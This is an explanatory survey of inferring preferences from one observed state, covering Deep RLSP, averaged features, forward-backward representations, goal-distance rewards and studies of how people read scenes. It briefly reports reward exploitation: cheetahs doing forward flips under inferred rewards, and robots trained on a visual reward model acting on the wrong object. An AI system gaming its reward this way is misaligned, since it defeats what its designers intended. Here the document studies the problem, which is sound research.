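The reward for running is obvious, so there is little practical need to infer it. Lindner and Shah also tried movements that are harder to describe in a formula. They used DADS, an algorithm that discovers distinct skills without being told what to achieve. From the cheetah's skills they chose balancing on the front leg and jumping, sampled states from the policies for these skills, and gave the states to the same methods.

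Only Deep RLSP and GAIL came close to reproducing the skills. A single state was enough for Deep RLSP to learn a rough version of balancing, but it worked less well for jumping, probably because one moment of balancing looks much like another, while a jump has several phases. A rising cheetah has a different posture and vertical speed from one about to land, so a single state shows only part of the movement.

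Lindner and Shah explain the balancing result as they do the house of cards. Very few kinds of behaviour would leave a cheetah upright on its front leg, so finding it there is strong evidence that it was trying to balance. AverageFeatures misses this evidence because it doesn't account for how the cheetah got there. It may also have the same difficulty as with the pole, since rewarding more of the observed tilt could make the cheetah tip over.

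These judgements rest on videos because there was no true reward to score the skills against. Lindner and Shah say that the cheetah has learned the general idea of balancing but isn't particularly good at it, and that its head sometimes touches the ground. They also trained a discriminator to compare the learned behaviour with the original, but the results were inconclusive. Videos can show that a cheetah is roughly balancing, but they can't reliably measure how close two methods are.

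More thorough training on the inferred rewards made both skills worse, and some of the cheetahs did forward flips. Flipping may exploit the exception in the argument about joint velocities, because a leg has to swing back but the whole body can keep rotating in the same direction. Even a small positive weight on rotation can then produce a large total reward. The brief training during Deep RLSP may have stopped before the policy learned to flip. If so, the reasonable behaviour in the videos depended partly on weak optimisation, and the inferred reward was not enough by itself to specify balancing or jumping.

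### What the cheetah's state leaves out

Alice's room is informative because it preserves the effects of what she did, sometimes for years, but the cheetah's state preserves very little evidence of what it did. The standard state variables omit even its horizontal position, which would show how far it had run. An expert running at 13 metres per second could be 260 metres from its starting point after 20 seconds, but an observer would see the same 17 numbers as if it had just reached that speed.

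The running tasks therefore test whether a method can tell what a body is doing now. The original reason for simulating the past was to infer preferences from effort accumulated over a long time, which these tasks don't test. AverageFeatures can outperform the other methods at running because the present speed is enough. Its success there is little reason to expect it to work in a room where the important evidence is an intact vase, and it failed to protect the vase in the grid worlds.

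Every running task also rewards going as fast as possible. If the expert had wanted to jog at 5 metres per second, its state would have shown that speed just as clearly, but AverageFeatures would probably have rewarded the cheetah for running faster. A test with a moderate target speed would show whether a method infers the speed the expert wanted or only the direction of its movement.

Another useful test would remove the velocities from the observed state, leaving only the cheetah's posture, which might be compatible with running forwards, running backwards or slowing down. If AverageFeatures still did well, the explanation based on visible speed would be wrong. If Deep RLSP did better than AverageFeatures, this would be much stronger evidence that simulating the past can recover information that the observed state doesn't contain.

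## Averaging features that already encode the dynamics

AverageFeatures, which uses the observed features themselves as reward weights, failed to protect Alice's vase or balance the pole. The cause may be the features rather than the averaging. The features described single states, and nobody had designed or trained them to show which states can follow which. *Forward-backward representations* are features trained to show this, and averaging them works much better on some tasks of the same kind.

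### Features that predict which states follow

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) wanted a robot to explore an environment without any reward and then act well for any reward specified later. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of later visits to s′, discounted by γ per step. The value of the action is the sum, over all states s′, of M(s, a, s′) times the reward at s′.

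Storing M for every policy and every pair of states is impossible, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two neural networks:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) · ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the exploration data. F summarises where the robot will go, and B summarises how it can get to s′. Both are lists of d numbers, as is the *task vector* z. The task vector selects a policy π_z, which takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z in every state. Training makes the predictions consistent from one recorded step to the next and needs no reward.

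Once somebody supplies a reward r, the task vector is

z = E[r(s)B(s)], averaged over the exploration data.

This works because the value of an action is the sum of M(s, a, s′) · r(s′) over s′. With the approximation of M, that sum becomes F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′)r(s′)B(s′), which is F(s, a, z) · z. The policy π_z therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, which makes it optimal.

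In the earlier world with a hall and a study, d = 2 is enough. F can be the expected discounted visits to each room, and z can be the reward in each room. With γ = ½ and a reward of 1 in the study, z = (0, 1). Crossing from the hall and then staying in the study gives F = (0, 2), because the discounted visits to the study sum to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Waiting one step before crossing gives F = (1, 1). The values F·z are 2 and 1, so the robot crosses at once.

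An exact representation may need as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. Practical models use far fewer and treat any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero.

### A goal state and an average of states

If the reward is 1 at a goal state g and 0 everywhere else, only one term of the average is nonzero, so z = ρ(g)B(g). Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the robot can use z = B(g).

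For imitation, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, reward each state by how much more often the expert visits it than the exploration data does. If ρ_e is the expert's distribution over states, then r(s) = ρ_e(s)/ρ(s) and

z = Σ ρ(s) · [ρ_e(s)/ρ(s)] · B(s) = Σ ρ_e(s)B(s).

The ρ cancels, leaving the average of B over the expert's states.

When the observer has only one state s_0, that average is B(s_0), so the formula gives an accidental snapshot the same task vector as an instruction to reach s_0. With exact features, this vector represents the overfitted reward that is 1 at s_0 and 0 elsewhere. Any more general preference has to come from how a limited set of features groups states together.

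### The same average with better features

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) note in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that a task vector z stands for the reward r(s) = B(s)·Σ_B⁻¹z. The matrix Σ_B holds the average product of every pair of features over the exploration data. Training pushes Σ_B towards the identity matrix, which would make the features *orthonormal*, meaning that the square of each feature averages 1 and the product of any two different features averages 0. If Σ_B is the identity, the reward is the dot product of B(s) and the average of B over the observed states. Apart from scale, this is AverageFeatures with B in place of φ.

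| | AverageFeatures | Averaged task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the observed states | Average of φ | Average of B |
| Reward for a state s | Average φ · φ(s) | Average B · B(s), if B is orthonormal |
| Source of the features | A person, or a network that reconstructs states | A network that predicts future visits |
| Source of the policy | New training on the reward | Selection from policies learned in advance |

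The reward that AverageFeatures assigns depends heavily on whether the features are orthonormal. Suppose the vase is broken in half the exploration data, and the features are a constant 1 and the number of broken vases, b. An intact vase gives (1, 0), so AverageFeatures assigns every state a reward of 1 and ignores the vase. Replacing b with 1 − 2b, which is +1 for an intact vase and −1 for a broken one, makes the features orthonormal. The intact vase then gives (1, 1), and the reward becomes 1 + (1 − 2b), which is 2 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one.

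The new features contain the same information as the old ones, but they measure the vase relative to what is usual in the data. This has the same effect as the subtraction that AverageFeatures leaves out. Pirotta and colleagues show that when features aren't orthonormal, the average has to be multiplied by the inverse of the matrix of the features' average products.

The same calculation works for several independent yes-or-no features. If the observed state has a feature that occurs in a share p of the data, having that feature adds 1/p to the reward. A house of cards present in 1% of the data would add 100, while dust present in 99% would add about 1. But a toy train that is equally likely to be at any of eight positions would add 8 for its observed position, four times as much as the intact vase, although Alice had no influence over where the train was.

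None of this arithmetic uses the dynamics, so exploration data alone could fix some of AverageFeatures' failures. Training B to predict visits should also help by making B distinguish a broken vase from an intact one. No policy can get from the first to the second, so F·B can't be accurate if B treats them as the same. An autoencoder may neglect the difference if the vase is a small part of the state.

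### One recording of an expert

Pirotta and colleagues tested averaged task vectors on 21 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. They trained ten forward-backward models per environment on exploration data without rewards. They then gave each method one recording of an expert and scored the method by the true reward it earned, as a percentage of the expert's.

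Averaging B over the recording scored 68.8% and took less than five seconds to produce a policy. The best method that trained a new policy for each recording scored 70.0% and took about seven hours. Using 100 recordings instead of one did not improve the averaging method's score (68.6%), which Pirotta and colleagues attribute to errors in the pretrained model.

The researchers also averaged the features of DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a variety of skills along with features that identify which skill produced a state. They combined states using the same rule, but the score was only 13.2%, so averaging is evidently not enough by itself. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the features, because DIAYN also has its own set of policies. Even the DIAYN policy that best matched the expert's actions scored just 16.8%, so the policies were probably poor too.

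Standing still is a useful test because AverageFeatures couldn't keep a pole upright. Averaged task vectors earned 971 on the four-legged robot's standing task and 722 on the walker's, compared with 972 and 988 for the expert. In both models B(s) has a fixed length, so with orthonormal features no state can earn more than s_0 under the reward B(s)·B(s_0), and the robot gains nothing by overshooting.

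The cheetah earned about 90% of the expert's return at walking but only 33% at running. No other method in the comparison exceeded 34% at running forwards from one recording, so the shared exploration data may have contained too little fast running. Policies learned in advance are quick to select, but their training limits how well they can perform. They can also perform worse if the environment changes. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) studies this problem with forward-backward models in altered versions of the walker, cheetah and four-legged environments.

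### When the order of the states matters

The average of B doesn't depend on the order in which the expert visited the states. Pirotta and colleagues compared averaging with a method that, at each step, sets z to B of the state ten steps ahead in the recording, so the robot pursues a moving goal. The moving-goal method scored 76.6%, compared with 68.8% for averaging.

Nearly all of that lead came from the maze. In the other three environments, the two methods' average scores were within two points of each other. Averaging's disadvantage is visible in four of the eight maze tasks.

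| Maze task | Averaging B | Following the recording | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the top-right room | 820 | 794 | 813 |
| Circulate along a square path | 772 | 886 | 953 |
| Circulate, fast horizontally and slow vertically | 347 | 573 | 936 |
| Reach the bottom-left room by the long route | −77 | 544 | 666 |

When the task is to reach a room, averaging does as well as the expert for three of the four rooms. For the bottom-right room it earns 528, compared with 618 for following the recording and 710 for the expert. On the long-route task, the true reward penalises the short route, but an average of visited states doesn't encode the need to pass through the other rooms first. This task accounts for 4.4 of the 7.8 points between the methods' overall scores. Ignoring order can't be the whole explanation, because a variant of averaging that limits the reward for any one state also ignores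 order, and it scored 348 on this task.

The advantage of following the recording also depended on where the recording began. In another test, the walking and running recordings started with the expert already walking or running, and the maze recordings started in a different room from the robot. In that test, following the recording scored 66.9% and averaging scored 66.1%.

Pirotta and colleagues say that ignoring the order of states was not a problem in their setup because the states include velocities. Where it is a problem, they suggest training B on pairs of consecutive states, which an observer with a single state does not have.

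### One pose for a humanoid

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested prompts consisting of a single state. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body whose state has 358 numbers. The model learned from 30 million steps of simulated practice and 29 hours of recorded human movement. The user requests a pose by supplying a state g, and the model runs the policy for z = B(g).

The researchers picked 50 poses by hand, looking for ones the body could reach and mostly hold. Of these, 38 came from movements in the training data. They set every velocity in the goal state to zero. Each trial lasted 300 steps, or ten seconds. *Success* means coming close to the pose at least once during the trial, and *proximity* measures how close the body was on average over the trial.

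| Method | Success | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Motivo, one pose as the prompt | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Larger version of Meta Motivo | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| One policy trained to reach any pose | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| A planner with a perfect simulator | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| A separate policy trained for each pose | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A single state is therefore enough to specify many poses, but the pretrained model often does worse than the separately trained policies. The planner often reached the pose without holding it. Tirinzoni and colleagues think this is because its objective ignored velocities. Zero velocity in the goal state specifies stopping in the pose, which a photograph of the pose could not show.

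A pose also doesn't specify how the body should reach it. Fifty human judges found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like than those of the separately trained policies for 69% of the poses. Meta Motivo's tendency toward natural motion came from the recorded human movement, not from the goal state.

These results concern states that somebody chose in order to communicate. The researchers selected stable poses and removed accidental velocities. An observer who catches a person mid-step instead sees a pose that nobody can hold, and doesn't know which parts of it matter. Meta Motivo's state also describes only the body, so it can't represent a vase or a house of cards.

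Later systems use similar prompts in more demanding settings. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses forward-backward features to control a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1, and accepts a single pose as a goal. *CrossBFM* (2026) addresses the assumption, also made by Deep RLSP, that every agent has the same body. It trains features for a new body so that their task vectors match those of an existing model, which lets the same goal and reward formulas work for both.

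Holding a pose may need its own training. *S-BFM* (2026) gives a humanoid a goal and the time remaining to reach it. When that time was short, a third training stage raised the share of trials in which the robot held the goal from 13.6% to 92.0% in one condition and from 39.2% to 89.6% in another. ScaleBFM, a controller described in *Physical AI* (2026), also receives future goal states and how far ahead each one lies. Both designs add information about time that a single state doesn't contain.

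### Distance to a picture of the goal

Another way to ask a robot to stay somewhere is to penalise its distance from a goal. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form as

R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)),

where φ and ψ turn the current state and the goal into feature vectors and d measures the distance between them. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses this reward with images. It learns visual features from what the robot sees, then rewards the robot for approaching its current best guess at a picture of the finished task.

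A distance reward solves the ice rink problem, because −|x + 5| is highest at −5 °C. It also suits the pole. With the earlier readings, the observed state earns 0, a perfectly upright pole earns −0.005, and a pole leaning 0.1 radians either way earns about −0.1. It suits the cheetah less well, because a cheetah that reproduces the expert's sprint perfectly still loses reward whenever its legs are at a different point in the stride than in the observed state.

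*GORDON* (2026) rewards closeness to the average features of the final frames of several demonstrations. Averaging 50 slightly leaning poles moves the target closer to upright, because the reward doesn't rescale the average as AverageFeatures does. But if half the demonstrations end with a cup on the left of a table and half with it on the right, the average may not match any successful result.

Small distances can also be misleading. *GORDON* points out that several states may be close to the goal in feature space without completing the task. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) argues that a distance should ideally reflect the minimum number of steps the robot needs to get from one state to the other. By that measure, a broken vase is infinitely far from an intact one, however similar the two pictures are. Finding such a distance requires knowledge of the dynamics, which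 forward-backward features are trained to encode.

In a related test, *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots on a drawer task using Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour from how it looks. Successes became more common, but so did failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object. The rate of these failures was 9.2 percentage points higher than in robots trained with the true reward, which increased only successes. A second visual reward model had the same effect as Robometer in all three of its training runs.

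Robometer doesn't measure the distance to a goal image, so the size of the effect may not carry over to methods that do. But the same mistake is possible with a goal image if opening the wrong drawer produces nearly the same features as opening the right one. If the image includes incidental details, even a perfect distance measure would also reward the robot for reproducing them.

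## How people read a single scene

A visitor who sees a house of cards and starts moving carefully has inferred a preference from one state, as RLSP tries to do. Psychologists have studied how people make such inferences, usually by showing them a scene and asking what somebody did there. Some of their models, like RLSP, add up the probabilities of the pasts that could have produced the scene.

### Cookie crumbs on a floor

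Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed people pictures of rooms laid out on a seven-by-seven grid. Each room had three possible goals in its corners, one to three doors, and a small pile of cookie crumbs that somebody had dropped while walking from a door to a goal. Forty people looked at 23 of these rooms and used sliders to rate how likely each goal was and, if there were several doors, how likely each door was.

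The model gives each combination of door and goal the probability

p(door, goal | crumbs) ∝ p(door, goal) · Σ p(crumbs | path) · p(path | door, goal), summed over all paths.

The last factor comes from a Boltzmann-rational planner that makes very few mistakes, so nearly all the probability goes to the shortest paths. Assuming the walker drops the crumbs at a random point on the path, p(crumbs | path) is 1 divided by the path's length if the path passes the crumbs and 0 otherwise.

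Suppose a room has one door. Every shortest path to goal A crosses the crumbs and covers 5 squares, every shortest path to B crosses them and covers 10, and no shortest path to C crosses them. The likelihoods for A, B and C are 1/5, 1/10 and 0, so an observer who starts out thinking the three goals equally likely should give A a probability of 67%, B 33% and C 0%.

People's average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also tried predicting the goal ratings from simple cues, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, but the correlation was only 0.49, even though they had fitted that rule to people's answers.

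In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the walker had taken. The share of drawn paths that ended at each goal or began at each door correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings, which supports the idea that people rate goals by reconstructing what happened. In a third experiment, people judged whether one person or two had been in rooms with two piles of crumbs. The model fitted less well (0.76), and with only 15 rooms the uncertainty was large (0.43 to 0.91).

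The researchers told participants that every door was equally likely and that walkers went directly to one of the three goals. The model makes the same assumptions, so its close fit shows that people can reason well from them, but not that people would choose the right assumptions for a real room.

### Open drawers and missing rice

What people leave behind depends on what they knew as well as what they wanted. Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *The Signature of All Things*, tested whether children understand this. Thirty-five children aged four to six compared pictures of a dresser with different drawers left open. They had to pick the picture that matched a person who knew exactly where an object was, knew roughly where it was, or had no idea. In other cases, the person remembered the location partway through the search or was only playing.

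RLSP can't make this distinction, because it assumes that Alice knows the state of the room. If she opens every drawer to find her keys, RLSP can only attribute the open drawers to her preferences, and may infer that she likes drawers open. The cookie-crumb model also assumes perfect knowledge, and Lopez-Brau and colleagues hoped to relax this assumption in later work.

Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children also learn from the absence of a trace, taking into account how hard the trace would have been to conceal. Lopez-Brau and colleagues illustrate the idea with an upside-down cup. Lifting the cup and putting it back will probably scatter some grains if it is full of rice, but need not leave a trace if it holds a few large stones.

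Suppose lifting the cup leaves something visible 90% of the time with rice and 5% of the time with stones. With rice, a clean table is then 10 times as likely if nobody lifted the cup as if someone did (1/0.1), but with stones it is only 1.05 times as likely (1/0.95).

### Noticing that somebody was there

*Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews this research and divides the problem into three tasks: noticing that a person shaped the scene, working out what they did, and explaining why. Participants in the crumb experiments didn't have to do the first task, because they were told that somebody had been in the room. RLSP doesn't do it either, since it assumes that Alice acted for T steps.

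From infancy, people associate order with somebody having created it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that researchers consider this tendency overactive, leading people to see intention where there is none. But the tendency can disappear, or even reverse, when gravity or another natural force could have produced the order. People then compare what is in the scene with what would have been there anyway, which is roughly the comparison that AverageFeatures leaves out. Small mistakes can also suggest that a person made something. In visual search tasks, people found block towers with slight, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones.

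People don't always reconstruct the past, though. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that people who see a messy room may call its owner disorganised without considering how the mess arose. This shortcut resembles AverageFeatures more than RLSP, and it would lead them to misjudge Bob, who was too busy to tidy up. It is still unclear how much people's everyday judgement depends on such associations.

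The review also describes objects people place as messages, such as a small item left on a seat to show that the seat is taken. An ordinary room can therefore contain both deliberate signals and accidental traces, and an observer has to tell them apart.

Knowing about the physical world and other creatures may not be enough for these inferences. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite studies of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys don't treat python tracks as a sign that a python is near, or a gazelle carcass in a tree as a sign of a leopard, even after seeing the predator and the trace together.

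### From a snapshot to a goal

The model for the crumbs simulates whole journeys, the slow method that Chandra and colleagues replaced by sampling backwards from the observed state. In their problem, an agent seen in state x is still on its way to an unknown goal g, and the likelihood is

p(x | g) = Σ p(start) · p(past | g) · p(future | g) / (length of past + length of future), summed over all pasts that end in x and all futures that lead from x to g.

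The algorithm estimates this sum from random samples. It produces each sample as follows:

1. Simulate the agent forwards from x until it reaches g, and count the steps.
2. Return to x and toss a weighted coin to decide whether the past begins there. If it does, go to step 4.
3. Otherwise, go back one step to a state the agent might have come from, favouring states from which an agent that wanted g would probably have made that move. Toss the coin again, and repeat until it stops the path.
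4. Multiply the path's weight by the probability that the agent started where the path begins, and divide by the total number of steps.

Choosing earlier states this way needs a correction, because the algorithm picks some too often and others too rarely. If it picks a state with probability 0.6, but an agent there would have moved to x with probability only 0.3, the algorithm multiplies the path's weight by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

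The coin replaces RLSP's fixed horizon. If each toss has a 1/5 chance of ending the path, a past of exactly three steps comes up about 10% of the time (0.8³ × 0.2), so the algorithm multiplies its weight by about 9.8 to compensate. Longer pasts come up less often and get larger corrections, so on average the estimate includes pasts of every length in the right proportions. In the room with the toy train and spare batteries, an observer could consider that Alice had only just arrived, instead of having to explain why she waited 98 steps to put a battery in the train.

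Chandra and colleagues took these techniques from computer graphics. A program that renders a picture can follow light backwards from the camera, because most rays that leave a lamp never reach it. Tracing an agent's path backwards may still miss the few places where the agent could have started, such as the red houses in a city, so the algorithm can store some forward paths from the possible starting points and join a backward path to one of them when they meet.

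The algorithm assumes that the agent wants to reach one goal state and computes a probability for every goal on a list, whereas RLSP estimates the weights of a reward. It can therefore infer which gem an agent is walking towards, but not a preference such as avoiding vases on the way.

### How much ten samples can do

Chandra and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of task. In the first, an agent walks across a grid to one of three gems. In the second, locked doors block the way and the agent may need a key. In the third, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with six letter blocks, and the observer has to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched.

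The table gives the average error with ten samples per goal, measured against the backward method's own answer after 1,000 samples. An error of 0.1 means that the estimate puts 10% of the probability on the wrong goals.

| Task | Simulating whole journeys | Sampling backwards from the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with two possible entrances | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Grid, starting anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
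| Doors and keys, agent holding no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Letter blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

Sampling backwards is clearly better, and its advantage matters most in the harder tasks. But with letter blocks, an estimate from ten samples still puts more than a third of the probability in the wrong place. Chandra and colleagues describe their method as up to 30,000 times more efficient, but they base that figure on how many samples earlier researchers used on the simple grid, not on how many they needed. With two entrances, simulating ten whole journeys gave an average error of only 0.063.

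For each kind of task, 200 people judged snapshots, and Chandra and colleagues report that the participants' answers correlated strongly with the algorithm's. People and the algorithm could both infer an indirect plan. For example, when the agent stood beside a green key, both concluded that it wanted the blue gem behind the locked door.

Another demonstration, without human participants, used a pole balanced on a cart. The picture showed the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not their velocities. The algorithm used a trained controller's policy for balancing the pole and a neural network that approximated the dynamics in reverse. From a picture of a nearly fallen pole, it inferred that the pole was falling fast and that the cart was moving quickly to catch it. When the pole was nearly upright, it inferred that the pole was hardly rotating, but it couldn't determine which way the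 cart was moving. Reasoning about the past can therefore recover some of the velocity information missing from a picture, at least when the observer already knows the controller's goal.

### Heat left on a chair

An ordinary photograph omits heat and ultraviolet light as well as velocity. Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Reversed Imaging*, call inferring the past from one colour image "structurally underdetermined", because an unlimited number of events could have led to the same picture. They added a thermal image, which can show where somebody has just been sitting, and an ultraviolet image, which can show skin oil or sunscreen left by a hand.

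They recorded 100 staged scenes in which a person sat down or stood up, touched something, moved an object, or spilled or cleaned up a liquid. Each action lasted up to 30 seconds, and the cameras then ran for three more minutes. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in words, received all three images and had to complete a sentence about which object the person had used and how. For events 30 seconds in the past, GPT-5 named the right action in 88.4% of cases and got the action, object and material all correct in 78.3%.

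These scores don't show how much heat and ultraviolet traces help, because every model in that comparison had them. In a separate test, Bacca and colleagues asked an image generator to redraw the scene as it had looked 30 seconds earlier. They measured how well the main object's position in the new image overlapped with its true position, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images supplied | Overlap |
|---|---|
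| Colour only | 0.41 |
| Colour and heat | 0.57 |
| Colour and ultraviolet | 0.64 |
| All three | 0.57 |
| All three, with a written description of the event | 0.74 |

Either kind of trace helped, but using both was no better than using ultraviolet alone. The best result also depended on the written description, which the generator did not have in the colour-only test.

The traces fade quickly. With all three images and the description, the overlap fell from 0.89 at 5 seconds to 0.51 at 180 seconds, though it was higher at 60 seconds than at 30. Bacca and colleagues model a patch of contact that starts at 34 °C in a room at 28 °C and cools exponentially. In their model, the patch is about 2.4 degrees warmer than the room after 30 seconds and 0.16 degrees warmer after two minutes.

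Because a heat trace cools, its temperature also indicates how long ago the event happened. The method normally requires this time as an input, much as RLSP requires T. When the researchers estimated it from the temperature instead, they got averages of 27, 56 and 114 seconds for events that were 30, 60 and 120 seconds in the past.

A colour image can be informative even when many pasts fit it, because some of those pasts are far more probable than others. A biscuit with a bite-shaped gap could have come out of the oven that way, but somebody probably bit it. Heat and ultraviolet images help by making the observed state more detailed. They can show that somebody sat on a chair, but they don't show why the person sat there.

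### Vision-language models and ordinary pictures

Newer tests use ordinary pictures and let the model answer in its own words. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about things that an image or video implies but doesn't show. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6%. On still images alone, the scores were 94.1% and 55.6%.

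Fifty of the questions, mostly about still images, ask what has already happened. GPT-6-astra got between 48% and 64% of these right at different reasoning levels, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. When Guo and colleagues gave several models tools for inspecting the pictures, scores on these questions rose by 18.9 points on average. Some of the failures therefore came from missing visible clues rather than poor reasoning about the past.

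The human score is high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of the 3,466 questions their annotators wrote, and removed any whose answers reviewers disagreed on. Their benchmark shows that models miss inferences people agree on, but it can't measure how often an arbitrary picture supports such an inference. Intentions were especially hard to ask about with a single image. Of the 51 questions about mental states, 46 use video because, as Guo and colleagues explain, intentions become apparent over time.

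A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) tested four models on 30 images and found that smaller models sometimes named the right intention while relying on the wrong visual cues.

An observer judging a possible past has to predict what it would have led to, and the best models still do this poorly from a picture. Ferrara (2026), in *DominoBench*, showed 30 models still images of balls, seesaws and dominoes and asked which people in the scene would die once somebody pushed the first ball. The images came in pairs, with a small difference that changed whether one person died. Without help, the best models were right about that person in at most 75% of images. Giving the same answer for both images in every pair would score 50%. The best models scored between 80% and 92% when Ferrara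 gave them the deciding calculation and its inputs, including speeds that a still image can't show. A model can therefore give a plausible account of a scene without being able to check whether the physics supports it.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Lopez-Brau and colleagues designed the pictures of rooms with cookie crumbs to call for different degrees of certainty, and compared people's answers with the model's. Because nobody had walked through the rooms, the comparison can show how people reason but not how often they are right about a real person's goal.

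Correlation can also be high when people's probabilities differ from the model's. In the room where the model gives the three goals 67%, 33% and 0%, answers of 50%, 33% and 17% would have a correlation of 1 with the model, even though they give a one-in-six chance to a goal the model rules out. Averaging the answers of 40 people also hides individual errors, so the average can match the model better than most of the people do.

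Measuring accuracy requires knowing what actually happened or what someone wanted. Bacca and colleagues knew the true action because they had staged it. The truth is harder to establish for evidence from real events. According to *VeriScene* (2026), no public dataset combines varied legal evidence with a verifiable physical account of the event, so its researchers invented 25 crime scenes. Guo and colleagues say their scores on mental states measure agreement with their annotators, not the truth about the people in the pictures.

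*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a benchmark of 3,477 recordings from 348 people that includes true goals. When vision-language models had to propose a goal without a list of options, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. But the models worked from video, sound, digital information and earlier behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure what a single image reveals.

### A short list of goals

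Experimenters usually tell participants which goals are possible, which makes a scene look more informative than it is. In the earlier example, the crumbs gave goal A a probability of 67%. If the room had three more goals beyond B, each with a ten-square path across the crumbs, the probability of A would fall to 33%. The crumbs would still favour A over B by 2 to 1, so most of the observer's confidence in A came from the experimenter's list of goals.

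A short list of possible goals also limits how much an observer can learn. Identifying one of three equally likely goals takes about 1.6 bits. In one of the tasks in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people saw an arrangement of blocks before and after somebody moved them, and chose which of two first moves the person had made. That takes only 1 bit, and the participants had two states to work from. By contrast, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that 9 to 11 letter blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. Identifying one of those words takes about 7 to 10 bits if all are equally likely.

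An observer who infers the right goal has still learned only part of the reward. If goal A is five steps away, a walker who would go up to 20 steps to reach it and one who would go up to 100 would both take the shortest path. The observer can't tell from the crumbs which walker left them, or what either would have avoided on the way.

Outside the laboratory, observers have to come up with a person's possible goals themselves. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* suggests that they do this by building on what the person has already achieved. Somebody who sees a kettle of boiled water, for example, soon thinks of tea. This keeps the number of goals manageable, but which goals come to mind depends on what the observer knows about how people usually use hot water. A goal that the observer never thinks of gets no probability.
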